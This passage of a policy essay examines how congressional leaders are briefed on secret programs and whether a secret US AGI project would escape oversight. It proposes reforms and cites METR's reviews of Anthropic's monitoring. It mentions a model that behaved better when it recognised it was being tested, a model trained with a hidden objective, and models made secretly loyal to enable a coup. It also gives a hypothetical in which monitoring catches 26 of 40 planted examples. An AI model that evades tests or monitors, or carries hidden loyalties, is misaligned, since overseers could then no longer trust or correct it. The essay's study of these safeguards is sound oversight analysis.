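Democrats found leverage outside the briefings when a FISA surveillance program needed new legislation to continue, which let them back their objections with votes. In June 2026 they joined some Republican civil libertarians in letting the program expire. Cotton warned that the consequences "could be fatal". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Democrats cited military operations without congressional approval and unqualified appointees in national security posts as reasons not to trust the administration.

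On November 3 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of voters, when polled, called the Iran war a major influence on their choice, and that Vice President JD Vance said the day after the election, "The reason we lost is the war." Voters could vote against the war because they knew about it. They do not seem to have held the advance briefings against the Democrats, though only four Democrats had received them.

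Curlee, a former CIA analyst whom the administration dismissed from the National Security Council staff, wants the new Congress to demand answers about the treatment of the intelligence agencies. Democrats will be better placed to do so once they take control in January 2027. The Gang of Eight will hardly change, because it has four members from each party whoever wins. But Democrats will chair both intelligence committees, so they can call hearings and propose committee rules on how the eight share information. Changing the statute would still require Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. It is unclear whether Democrats intend to propose new rules or try to change the statute.

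Some practices have improved without a change in the law. Gabbard resigned in June, and her successor, Jay Clayton, resumed the briefings on election threats that her office had stopped in 2025. In late November, intelligence officials also briefed staff from both intelligence committees and aides to the leaders of both chambers, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026). The officials described in broad terms what the agencies had collected on Alice Huang, who helped run a Singapore data center company suspected of diverting Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. They admitted that they still did not fully understand her role.

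## Would a secret AGI project repeat the pattern?

The November briefing on Nvidia's chips concerned technology that the United States wants to keep from China. A government determined to stay ahead could go further and secretly build the most capable AI itself. The project would probably aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. No such project is publicly known, so any answer has to be inferred from older secret programs and from what outsiders have learned by examining AI companies.

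### What is publicly known

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made it its top annual recommendation that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The program would include multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The commission did not ask for secrecy, and it would be hard to hide the program from Congress if Congress had created it. But the original Manhattan Project is the best-known American example of a huge program that most legislators knew nothing about.

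Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had described a more secretive version that June in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. In the chapter "The Project", he predicted that the government would take charge of AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He offered this mainly as a forecast. He thought the companies might stay in private hands and work for the government much as defense contractors do.

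The Trump administration has compared its Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project. Under the program, the Energy Department is building AI tools for scientific research. The program is public, and AGI is not its stated goal.

Government agencies also use commercial AI for classified work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for national security agencies and said that some agencies were already using them. A month later the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These arrangements give officials and companies practice at working together in secret, though running a company's model on a classified network is very different from secretly building a better one.

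No report of a secret AGI project has been confirmed, but that is only weak evidence that no such project exists. The warrantless surveillance program ran for four years before the press revealed it.

Parts of the government's AI policy have been secret. In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. A regulatory framework in Trump's AI executive order was still unreleased on October 6. That day, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators wanted to know how much the industry had influenced the framework.

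On September 14, Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, asked for a classified briefing for all senators. According to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), he wanted officials to explain how they test the most capable models before release, how they keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and how they would defend hospitals, power grids and election systems against AI-enabled attacks. In his announcement, he did not give a date or say who would attend. By early December, no report had appeared that the administration had held the briefing or refused to.

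Schumer belongs to the Gang of Eight, so he could have asked for a briefing for the eight alone. He instead asked for one that all hundred senators would hear and could presumably discuss with one another, though it would still have left out the public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that Schumer made a serious mistake as majority leader in 2023 by conducting much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. They have a good point about ordinary legislation, but some of what Schumer asked for in September, such as plans for defending power grids, probably does need to stay classified.

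### How would Congress find out?

Building an AI system is not covert action, because it does not by itself influence conditions abroad. The president would therefore not need a finding, and the protections of the 2010 law, including the review every 180 days, would not apply. The president might need one if the government used the system to sabotage a foreign laboratory or sway a foreign election. Even then, some operations could fall outside the covert action rules, because in 2018 Congress declared clandestine military operations in cyberspace a traditional military activity, which the definition of covert action excludes.

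If the Defense Department ran the project, it could designate the project a special access program, a classified program with stricter access rules than its classification level requires. Under Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1987, the secretary of defense must normally report on these programs every year to the armed services and appropriations committees. The law also ordinarily bars a new program from starting until 30 days after those committees receive notice of it.

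The secretary can leave information out of the reports by determining that including it "would adversely affect the national security". Officials call a program with this exemption a waived special access program. The secretary must then give the missing information, and the reasons for the waiver, to the chair and senior minority member of each chamber's armed services committee, appropriations committee and defense appropriations subcommittee. At most twelve legislators would therefore hear about the project, and fewer if someone held two of these posts.

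No Gang of Eight position automatically puts its holder in this group. So the Speaker and the leaders of the intelligence committees might know nothing about an AGI project that the leaders of the armed services committees had known about for years. A similar law covers special access programs at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons.

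If the CIA or the National Security Agency (NSA) ran the project instead, the agency would have to report to both full intelligence committees. But by custom it might tell only the Gang of Four or the Gang of Eight, as happened with surveillance.

| Arrangement | Narrowest likely audience in Congress | Does the 180-day review apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department program | Up to 12 leaders of the defense committees | No |
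| Nuclear weapons laboratory program | Leaders of the defense committees | No |
| CIA or NSA program | Gang of Four or Gang of Eight, by custom | No |
| Company project, with informal government help | Possibly nobody | No |
| Use of the AI in a covert action | Gang of Eight | Yes |

The table is partly inference, since nobody has publicly tested these laws on an AGI project. The fourth row is the least certain. A company that built AGI with its own money and quietly shared the results with the White House would not be running a government program, and none of these laws clearly requires anyone to report that arrangement to Congress.

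The government could also try to treat AI research as it treats nuclear weapons research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. No comparable law covers AI. Officials can demand secrecy from a company that signs a classified contract, but they would probably need a new statute to impose it on the whole industry. Congress would have to debate that statute, and the debate would at least alert every member to the subject.

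### The precedent of 1944

By early 1944 the War Department had been funding the atomic bomb for well over a year from larger budget lines with vague names. The requests were becoming too big to hide without help. On February 18 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, went to the office of Speaker Sam Rayburn with General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research. They told Rayburn and the majority and minority leaders of the House, John McCormack and Joseph Martin, about the bomb. In June Stimson and Bush held a similar meeting with four senators: Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

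Martin, the House Republican leader, recalled in a 1960 memoir that the visitors wanted Congress to provide another $1.6 billion without any sign of what it was for. Stimson warned that Germany might win the war overnight if it got the weapon first. The leaders agreed, and Congress approved the money.

Several of the five conditions were present. The War Department chose the audience, and the seven legislators had no scientists of their own to tell them whether the bomb would work or what it would do. They could not explain the spending to their colleagues. But unlike Rockefeller, they had leverage, because Stimson could not get the money without their active help. A refusal from Rayburn would have been a serious problem.

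They do not seem to have used this leverage to ask for anything, probably because they agreed with the project. The country was in a declared war, and building the bomb before Germany did needed little defending. They had influence over the project's budget but not its purpose, and as far as is known, nobody consulted them as a group on whether or how to use the bomb.

Legislators outside the group had a harder time getting answers. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, began asking about a plant in Washington State in 1943. Stimson telephoned and asked him to stop, and Truman agreed at once. He learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945. But Representative Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, kept pressing. In early 1945 he objected to approving more money without an explanation, and in May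 officials let him and four colleagues tour the project's plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

Engel's visit suggests that a legislator who can hold up funding may get more information than one who only asks. But the visit came very late, about two months before the first atomic test.

### Could a legislator judge the project?

A good attorney would have helped Rockefeller a great deal on surveillance, since the main dispute was about what the law allowed. A legislator briefed on a secret AGI project would need to answer questions that few lawyers could help with: what the system can do, whether it has picked up aims its developers did not intend (called misalignment), and whether anyone would notice if it acted on them.

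In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the center of the debate over AI safety. A senator in a secret briefing might therefore be judging a system much more advanced than anything their office had tried.

Legislators can at least get outside advice on AI in general, which they could not do for a surveillance program that no outsider knew about. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bipartisan briefing on the technology's dangers. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the researcher Ajeya Cotra among the planned speakers. Such experts could help a senator ask better questions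 about a secret project, but they could not check the answers.

The best evidence on what a closer look can add comes from a private company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses at length whether the company's own models could cause catastrophic harm. It argues that hidden, severe misalignment was very unlikely in these models. The public version omits some material, but METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, read the internal version.

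Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk had probably been low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

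A legislator told only that the risk was low would have heard a conclusion METR agreed with, but would have missed the most important part, which was why the risk was low. Models that are safe because they are well monitored may stay safe as they improve, but models that are safe because they are weak become dangerous as they improve. The reviewers learned the reason from a document alone, in what they called a "relatively lightweight" review. That is quite a strong case for letting someone qualified read the papers, even if full access to a project is out of the question.

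METR's researchers had much better access for their next review, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reports that the company gave them access to internal systems similar to that of employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. At 40 hours a week, that comes to roughly 1,100 hours, compared with the one hour the eight leaders got on Iran in February 2026.

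In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version of the report, in which the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

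An official who briefs eight legislators could do the same thing without lying. A sentence like "Not yet by a factor of 2" is likely to be copied onto a slide, while the doubts about it stay in the longer document.

Access to experts has limits too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behavior, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. METR's estimate of the speedup was about two, and its staff would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. So a legislator with excellent advisers might still face experts who disagree, and officials who favor the project could pick the more reassuring experts.

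METR was also in a similar position to a briefed legislator in one respect. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, whereas Rockefeller had to seal his doubts in an envelope.

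### How long does a briefing stay accurate?

A briefing beforehand can cover most of what matters about a raid that is over in a night, but AI systems keep changing after legislators are briefed on them. Engineers train new versions, connect them to other systems and give them more freedom to act, so a fair description in January may be badly out of date by July.

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests of AI models into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 7 points every 180 days.

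By comparison, OpenAI's earlier models o1 (December 2024) and o3 (April 2025) were only about four points apart. So even if the law's 180-day review applied to an AGI project, the project could make a larger advance than that between reviews without the president having to explain it.

The reports on special access programs come only once a year, and the trend on the index is a gain of 14 points in that time. A project that used AI to speed up its own research might move faster. If it doubled the pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has roughly done compared with its own earlier progress, it would gain about 28 points in a year. The comparison is loose because METR used Anthropic's version of the index and a different baseline.

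The calculation shows only how much can change between reports, and index points do not measure danger. A model could gain seven points by getting better at mathematics without affecting anyone's safety, or it could gain very little while engineers gave it control over something important.

Suppose, for illustration, that officials truthfully tell a member in January that a project is safe, and that each month there is a 3% chance that some change makes it unsafe. The chance that it has become unsafe is about 17% by July and 31% by the following January. A member who had no good reason to object at the briefing, and so stayed silent, may have a strong reason a year later without having heard anything new.

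This would considerably worsen the last of the five conditions, that the executive later cites the briefing as consultation or consent. With surveillance, officials already blurred the line between the activities that leaders had supported and those that government lawyers thought unlawful. With AGI, officials could cite a briefing on one model as consent to its successors. The member would then have to explain publicly, if they could, why the models were different. To do so, they would need to understand the technology well.

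### Would members have more power over AGI?

The fourth condition, the lack of a vote, might constrain overseers less than it did on surveillance. The commission's proposal would need very large appropriations, and the leaders who hear about waived special access programs include the people who write the defense spending bills. They could refuse to help hide the money, as Rayburn could have in 1944. An AGI project under the Defense Department could therefore be easier for its overseers to stop than Bush's surveillance program was for Rockefeller.

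Private money would weaken this advantage. The atomic bomb had no commercial use in 1944, so the government had to pay for nearly all of it. AI companies raise money from investors and customers, and they would build data centers and train better models even without a secret government project. Officials might need only a modest contract, or none, to get early access to what a company had built, and a smaller request would give the appropriators less to bargain with.

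Members would also be freer to act in public. In 2003, any bill on the surveillance program risked revealing it, but Congress already debates AI openly. In a November 19, 2026 letter to Schumer and Senator Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader, John Hickenlooper urged lawmakers to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also suggested a select committee on AI. A briefed member with secret worries could support a general rule such as that ban without giving a reason.

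That would help only partly. The executive would probably ask for an exemption for national security work, and secrecy rules would stop the briefed member from telling colleagues why the exemption was dangerous. The member would also be arguing against officials who could hint that they knew more.

Agreement could explain legislators' silence about a secret AGI project even better than it explained their silence about surveillance. Stimson persuaded congressional leaders in 1944 partly by describing what would happen if Germany got the bomb first, and officials could make the same argument about China and AGI. Many legislators already believe it. A member who shares that fear might read a troubling safety report and conclude that slowing down was the greater risk. That member would be an ally of the project rather than a co-opted opponent, but their judgment would still depend on what officials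 told them about how close China was to AGI.

### Could anyone keep an AGI project secret?

The strongest reason to doubt the scenario is that an AGI project would be much larger than the surveillance program. It would need enormous data centers, which show up in satellite pictures and on the local power grid, and many chips from a few suppliers. It would also need researchers who now work for commercial laboratories, and colleagues, investors and journalists would notice if they disappeared.

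Their absence could be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. Today thousands of people follow AI research closely enough to notice something similar.

The Manhattan Project shows that a large workforce does not guarantee that Congress will find out about a secret project. At its peak it employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making, and nearly all of Congress was unaware of it until the bombing of Hiroshima. Soviet spies knew far more about the bomb than almost any legislator did. Officials now would have a harder time keeping such a project from Congress, because they would not have wartime censorship and the press would be less cooperative.

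A completely hidden project therefore seems less likely than one whose existence is public but whose most important details are secret. The government might announce a partnership with AI companies and tell only a few legislators what the newest model could do, what went wrong in testing, or what the military planned to use it for. This would be a shallow secret in Pozen's terms, because other legislators would know that information was being withheld. The Democratic senators who wanted answers about the unreleased framework were in this position. They could complain openly, which most of the Senate could not have done about surveillance in 2003, but complaining did not get them the framework.

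Some of this secrecy would be justified. A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would get most of the benefit of the project for a fraction of the cost. Anthropic gave a related reason for its redactions, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. An adversary could also use a detailed account of a system's weaknesses to attack it.

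AI adds a reason for secrecy that no earlier program had. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) notes that Anthropic described certain weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted risk report, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A future model that had read about those weaknesses might be better able to exploit them. The precaution is sensible, and a government project would have at least as much reason to take it. But officials could keep the details off the internet and still show them on paper, in a secure room, to a legislator and an expert with the right clearance.

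## What would let a few briefed legislators act as a check?

Bringing an expert into the secure room would remove one of the five conditions, the member's lack of help. The executive would still choose the audience, and the member would still have no vote. Most proposed reforms address only one or two of the conditions, so a briefed legislator would need several reforms together to act as a check. Each chamber of Congress can adopt some of them by changing its own rules, but others require a statute, which a president can veto.

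### Counsel and technical advice

The law professor Kathleen Clark proposed one of the simplest remedies, summarized in Point of Order (2011). Committee leaders who receive a restricted briefing could share it with cleared committee staff when they need "counsel", by which Clark means expert advice of any kind, not only legal advice. The committees would write this into their own rules, so no president could veto it.

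Harman's experience suggests how much even a little legal advice could have helped. By her account, summarized in Balkinization (2008), officials assured the members briefed on warrantless surveillance that senior Justice Department officials reviewed the program's legality every 45 to 60 days. After the press revealed the program in December 2005, almost three years after her first briefing, Harman called a former CIA general counsel. She got her "first inkling" from that call that the program did not comply with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Harman had reason to play down what she had understood earlier, but a good lawyer could plausibly have spotted the problem in one conversation.

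Two more people with clearances would add little risk of leaks to a large program, though leaks are the usual objection to letting legislators bring advisers. The bigger problem is that an adviser who only hears a briefing cannot test a legal opinion or a safety report. Aides attended many of the CIA interrogation briefings without seeing the Justice Department's opinions, and they seem to have helped only somewhat. Advisers therefore need a right to see the documents as well as attend the briefings.

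Senators on the intelligence committee already have aides they could bring to briefings. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2018 that the Senate had agreed in 2004 to pay for a staff member to represent each of them on the committee, and that the House had no equivalent. But few of these aides could evaluate an AI model. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published in 2026 by Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, suggests bringing in technical experts on fellowships. It also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

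### A record that Congress keeps

In 2010 the Congressional Research Service suggested that committee procedures could let the eight take notes and consult one another more formally. Former executive branch officials had told the service that they often briefed the eight individually, sometimes by secure telephone. Members briefed separately may not know whether their colleagues heard the same thing or whether anyone objected.

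The rejected House plan of 2009 would have sent a member's written objection to the president within 48 hours. Congress could do part of this without a statute by opening a file for every restricted briefing, containing members' notes, questions and any answers. The committees already have secure offices for classified papers, and Rockefeller kept his sealed copy of the letter to Cheney in one of them. Storing the files there would help answer any objection from officials that each file is one more copy of a secret.

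A formal record could also backfire, because a blank objection form would look more like consent than silence does now. The form should therefore let a member answer "I cannot tell", which is roughly what Rockefeller wrote in 2003. The committees could also adopt a rule that attending a briefing does not imply approval.

These changes would weaken the last condition, the later use of the briefing as proof of consent, but would not remove it while the executive controls what becomes public. Harman, for example, could not publish her letter about the interrogation tapes until the CIA declassified it. A fairer arrangement would require the release of at least a short unclassified version of a member's objection whenever officials publicly cite the briefing.

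### Limits that expire

Under the 2010 law, a president can keep a covert action from the full committees indefinitely by writing a new explanation every 180 days. The Congressional Research Service had offered Congress a stricter option, in which the restriction would last only while sensitive operations were under way. The eight, rather than the executive, would decide when to tell the other committee members.

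A fixed deadline would be easier to enforce. For example, the restriction could lapse after 30 days unless the committee voted to extend it. If it lapsed, the briefed members could talk to their colleagues. The president would still decide who is briefed for the first month, which is long enough for most raids and rescues.

Committee members would be in the awkward position of voting on whether to remain ignorant of something, but they would at least be deciding for themselves. They could rely on a general description, which the 2010 law already requires for covert actions, and on a recommendation from the two committee leaders who knew the details.

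Congress could instead leave the decision to those two leaders, but the result would depend on what happens when they disagree. Under Mac Thornberry's 2009 amendment, the president would have got the restriction if they disagreed. If a disagreement ended the restriction instead, one opposition leader could open any program to the committee. That is a lot of power for one legislator, though much less than a veto, since the program could continue.

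### Money that depends on notice

Block describes a fiscal year 2007 intelligence bill that would have made spending on intelligence activities conditional on notifying Congress. The president would have had to inform the full committees of every covert action, or at least tell them that they were not being fully informed and why.

Such a condition partly makes up for the members' lack of a vote. They still could not reject a program, but an agency could not lawfully spend money on it while keeping the committees uninformed.

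A president willing to break the notification rules might break the spending rules too. But secret programs need budget officers and agency lawyers to approve payments, and a funding condition would give these people a reason to ask whether Congress knew. The condition would work less well if the money didn't come from Congress, as happened with the Nicaraguan rebels after 1984 and might happen with an AGI project.

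### A Gang of Eight that could sue

In the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, Block proposed turning the Gang of Eight into a permanent joint committee of the House and Senate, with the power to issue subpoenas and to sue the executive on behalf of Congress. Leadership would rotate between the chambers, perhaps with the chairs of the House and Senate intelligence committees swapping the roles of chair and deputy each year. The chair and deputy would both have to agree to any subpoena or lawsuit.

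The unusual structure is meant to solve the problem of standing. Federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has suffered a concrete injury that a court could remedy. Block argues that when a president hides a program from the intelligence committees, the injury is to Congress as an institution, so individual members generally cannot sue over it. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed a suit by the Arizona legislature, after noting that both chambers had voted to authorize it. In 2019 it held that one chamber of Virginia's legislature could not assert interests belonging to the whole legislature. A joint committee that both chambers had authorized in advance would be more like the Arizona legislature than the single Virginia chamber.

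In these lawsuits, judges would decide only whether the president could lawfully keep a surveillance program from the committees, not whether the program itself was legal. Block designed the suits for intelligence activities other than covert action, because the law's Gang of Eight exception covers only covert action. Bush's surveillance program would have been a good test case.

Courts are slow, however. A House committee that had subpoenaed documents from Attorney General Eric Holder went to court in 2012 and got a ruling in 2016. Judges also tend to defer to presidents on national security. Block replies that subpoenas often work through political pressure. In September 2019 the House intelligence committee's chair, Adam Schiff, publicly subpoenaed a whistleblower complaint that the administration was withholding. Within two weeks Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry.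 That example is less encouraging for secret programs, because Schiff could reveal that a complaint existed without exposing an intelligence operation.

Party politics is a more serious weakness. If the president's party controlled both chambers, its members would probably hold both posts needed to approve a subpoena, and the joint committee might never act. Creating the committee could also be difficult. Block notes that each chamber could adopt the necessary resolution by simple majority, but that ending a Senate filibuster on a rules change takes two-thirds of the senators voting.

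The proposal would give members some power in place of a vote, and they could obtain documents by subpoena. It would do less to preserve a record of what they heard, because Block wants to give the new committee the intelligence committees' exemptions from the usual record-keeping rules. Block also doubts that presidents would move programs to the military to avoid the committee, since intelligence law gives presidents more room to withhold information. This is less reassuring for an AGI project, because the Defense Department could report it to a few leaders of different committees.

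The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, could send bills directly to both chambers, and many considered it one of the strongest committees in Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress abolished the committee in 1977 partly because it seemed to have a conflict of interest, since it both influenced atomic energy policy and oversaw the agency that carried out that policy. This resembles Selznick's informal co-optation. A joint committee on AGI could end up the same way if its members became proud of the project.

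### Which AGI safeguards would reach Congress?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), also from Forethought, warns that a few people could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. For example, a project's leaders might train its models to be secretly loyal to them, and the military might then use those models. The paper's proposed safeguards include sharing information about what the models can do, who is using them and how the project prevents misuse. When this information is too sensitive to publish, the paper recommends still sharing it with employees, executive officials, outside experts and legislators, "including multiple people from all major parties".

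They also want independent auditors to have enough access to check that the information is accurate and that any redactions are justified. In support, they cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the model's training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. A legislator who can only question the briefers is in much the same position as the team that failed.

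Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. They reply that some, such as contract terms between companies and the government, are hard for one side to change, and that people may not attempt a coup unless they see an easy opportunity. They would rather avoid a single national project unless it were needed to reduce other risks. If one went ahead, they would want legislative committees and courts to oversee it.

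Under Forethought's 2026 proposals, government agencies would comprehensively log their use of AI, and the logs would count as federal records. Software would automatically report suspicious AI behavior to an oversight body, such as a special court or a congressional committee. This could partly replace the "fire alarms" that secret programs lack, since an alert would not depend on a victim noticing anything. But if the agency running the AI decides what counts as suspicious, it can prevent the software from reporting its own misconduct.

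The same proposals would help the Government Accountability Office examine AI in national security. The 2010 intelligence law reaffirmed the office's authority to audit intelligence agencies, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence excluded "intelligence capabilities and activities" from its policy of cooperating with the office, which could cover most of what an auditor would need to see.

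*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes the strongest control over the technology itself. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or block the project's main steps, such as training a model with more computing power than before or using a finished model for new kinds of research. Before each step, engineers would have to present evidence that it was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Appointments could follow the example of the agency that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates that agency's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party.

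Such a board would understand the technology far better than eight politicians would. But reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, executive officials and the project's internal auditors, not directly to Congress. The board would also have no say if the president planned to misuse a well-behaved model, because it would judge only technical safety.

| Safeguard | Proposed by | Where the information or power goes |
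|---|---|---|
| Briefings for legislators of all major parties | Davidson and colleagues | Congress |
| Auditors with deep access | Davidson and colleagues | Outside auditors, who could report to Congress |
| Logs of AI use | Forethought | Executive agencies, unless Congress obtains them |
| Automated alerts | Forethought | A court or congressional committee |
| Government Accountability Office audits | Forethought | Congress |
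| Board with binding authority | Hastings-Woodhouse | The project itself, under a law passed by Congress |
| Specialized inspector general | Hastings-Woodhouse | The executive branch, with some findings sent to Congress |

Congress could also write a general law on high-risk national security AI. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks 2023) suggests using the covert action statute as a model. A Lawfare review of law professor Ashley Deeks's later book says the law would require reports like those on covert action and notifications of certain decisions like those required by the War Powers Resolution. In *The Double Black Box*, published in Just Security, Deeks argues that outsiders with different missions help counter the biases of the people running a program. Such a law could cover AI projects that fall outside the covert action rules, but if it followed the covert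 action statute too closely, it would include the Gang of Eight exception.

### An invented training run

Suppose the Defense Department briefs the senior minority member of the Senate Armed Services Committee on a secret training run that starts that day. The run will take 120 days and use four times as much computing power as training the department's last model did. The briefers truthfully say that the last model passed its safety tests. They leave out the test report's warning that the model sometimes seemed to recognize when it was being tested, and behaved better when it did.

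Under the reformed rules, the senator can bring a lawyer and an AI specialist, and the committee keeps their notes. An independent evaluator reads the project's documents and tests its monitoring by planting 40 examples of forbidden behavior. The limit on who may know about the project lapses after 30 days unless the committee renews it. Once it lapses, the project keeps its funding only if the committee is informed.

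| Time | What the senator can learn | What the senator can say | What the senator can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice, day 1 | The run's size and purpose; that the last model passed | Doubts, to the briefers or the secretary of defense | Nothing alone |
| Present practice, day 30 | Nothing new, unless officials volunteer it | The same | Nothing alone |
| Present practice, day 120 | Perhaps that training has finished | The same | Nothing alone; could oppose money in the next defense bill |
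| Reformed briefing, day 1 | That the test report contains a warning, because the specialist asks to read it | "I cannot tell whether this is safe", in a record Congress keeps | Nothing alone |
| Reformed briefing, day 25 | That the monitoring caught only 26 of the 40 planted examples | The findings, to the secretary and the other briefed leaders | Nothing alone, but officials now want the limit renewed |
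| Reformed briefing, day 30 | Whether colleagues share the concern, if the limit lapses | The whole case, in a closed committee meeting | With a majority, the committee can propose limits on funding or use |

The biggest change comes on day 30, when the senator can start to gather votes. Training still has 90 days to run, so officials have time to improve the monitoring or postpone using the model. On day 25 the senator might already be able to bargain for either step by offering to support a renewal.

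The reforms do not guarantee a good result. The president's party might control the committee and vote to renew the limit, though the senator could then at least prove that they had opposed it. The evaluator might be wrong. The committee cannot cut off money by itself, because that requires a law.

Thirty days could also be too long, because a three-week run would finish before the limit expired. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends requiring technical teams to report at regular intervals, after a set increase in computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and whenever a dangerous capability appears. According to the paper, company safety policies have set the computing threshold at a twofold increase for OpenAI, fourfold for Anthropic and sixfold for Google DeepMind. Congress could use similar triggers for its own notices. The run in this example would have required a new notice under the OpenAI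 or Anthropic threshold.

Even with these reforms, a briefed senator cannot order anyone to stop. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, a junior engineer who suspected an imminent danger could halt the training run at once, but a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. This makes sense in an emergency, since the engineer would see the problem first.

### Does the president control who may know?

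Presidents have long argued that the Constitution lets them decide who sees national security secrets. Their lawyers often cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance, and he asked a federal employment board to review the decision. The Court ruled that the board could not second-guess the denial. It added that the president's authority to control access to such information comes from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant".

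A broad reading of that sentence would make many of these reforms unconstitutional. If the president alone decides who may know a secret, Congress cannot require officials to brief a full committee or admit an outside evaluator.

But *Egan* was about an employee's clearance and did not involve a request from Congress. The Court also said that judges are reluctant to intrude on military and national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that legislation can make a difference. Block cites Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 *Youngstown* case, which held that a president's powers fluctuate depending on what Congress has done, and that congressional inaction can invite presidents to act alone. Vicki Divoll, the former Senate committee lawyer, goes further, arguing that Congress is constitutionally entitled to whatever executive information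 it needs to legislate, spend and investigate.

The Supreme Court has never settled how far a president may withhold secrets from the intelligence committees. The objection is stronger against some reforms than others. It is weak against rules on notes, objections and discussions among members, because these govern what Congress does with information it already has. Members of Congress do not need security clearances to receive secrets. Funding conditions also have a firm basis because the Constitution gives Congress control of spending, though a president could argue that a particular condition interferes with military command.

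The outside evaluator is more vulnerable because executive agencies grant clearances, including those of congressional staff. *Egan* therefore applies more directly, and officials could refuse to clear the senator's chosen expert. Congress could avoid much of this fight by hiring a few AI specialists and getting them cleared before they were needed for any particular project.

### Would presidents stop telling anyone?

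In April 2007 the Bush administration threatened to veto the bill that tied intelligence funding to notification. According to Block, the administration warned that an "all-or-nothing approach" would "discourage, rather than encourage, the sharing of extraordinarily sensitive information". In other words, a president who had to tell either every committee member or none might tell none.

This was a threat as well as a prediction, but it deserves serious consideration. Carter and Reagan each kept an operation from all eight leaders, and Trump did the same before the Venezuela raid, when the rules for limited notice were fairly lenient.

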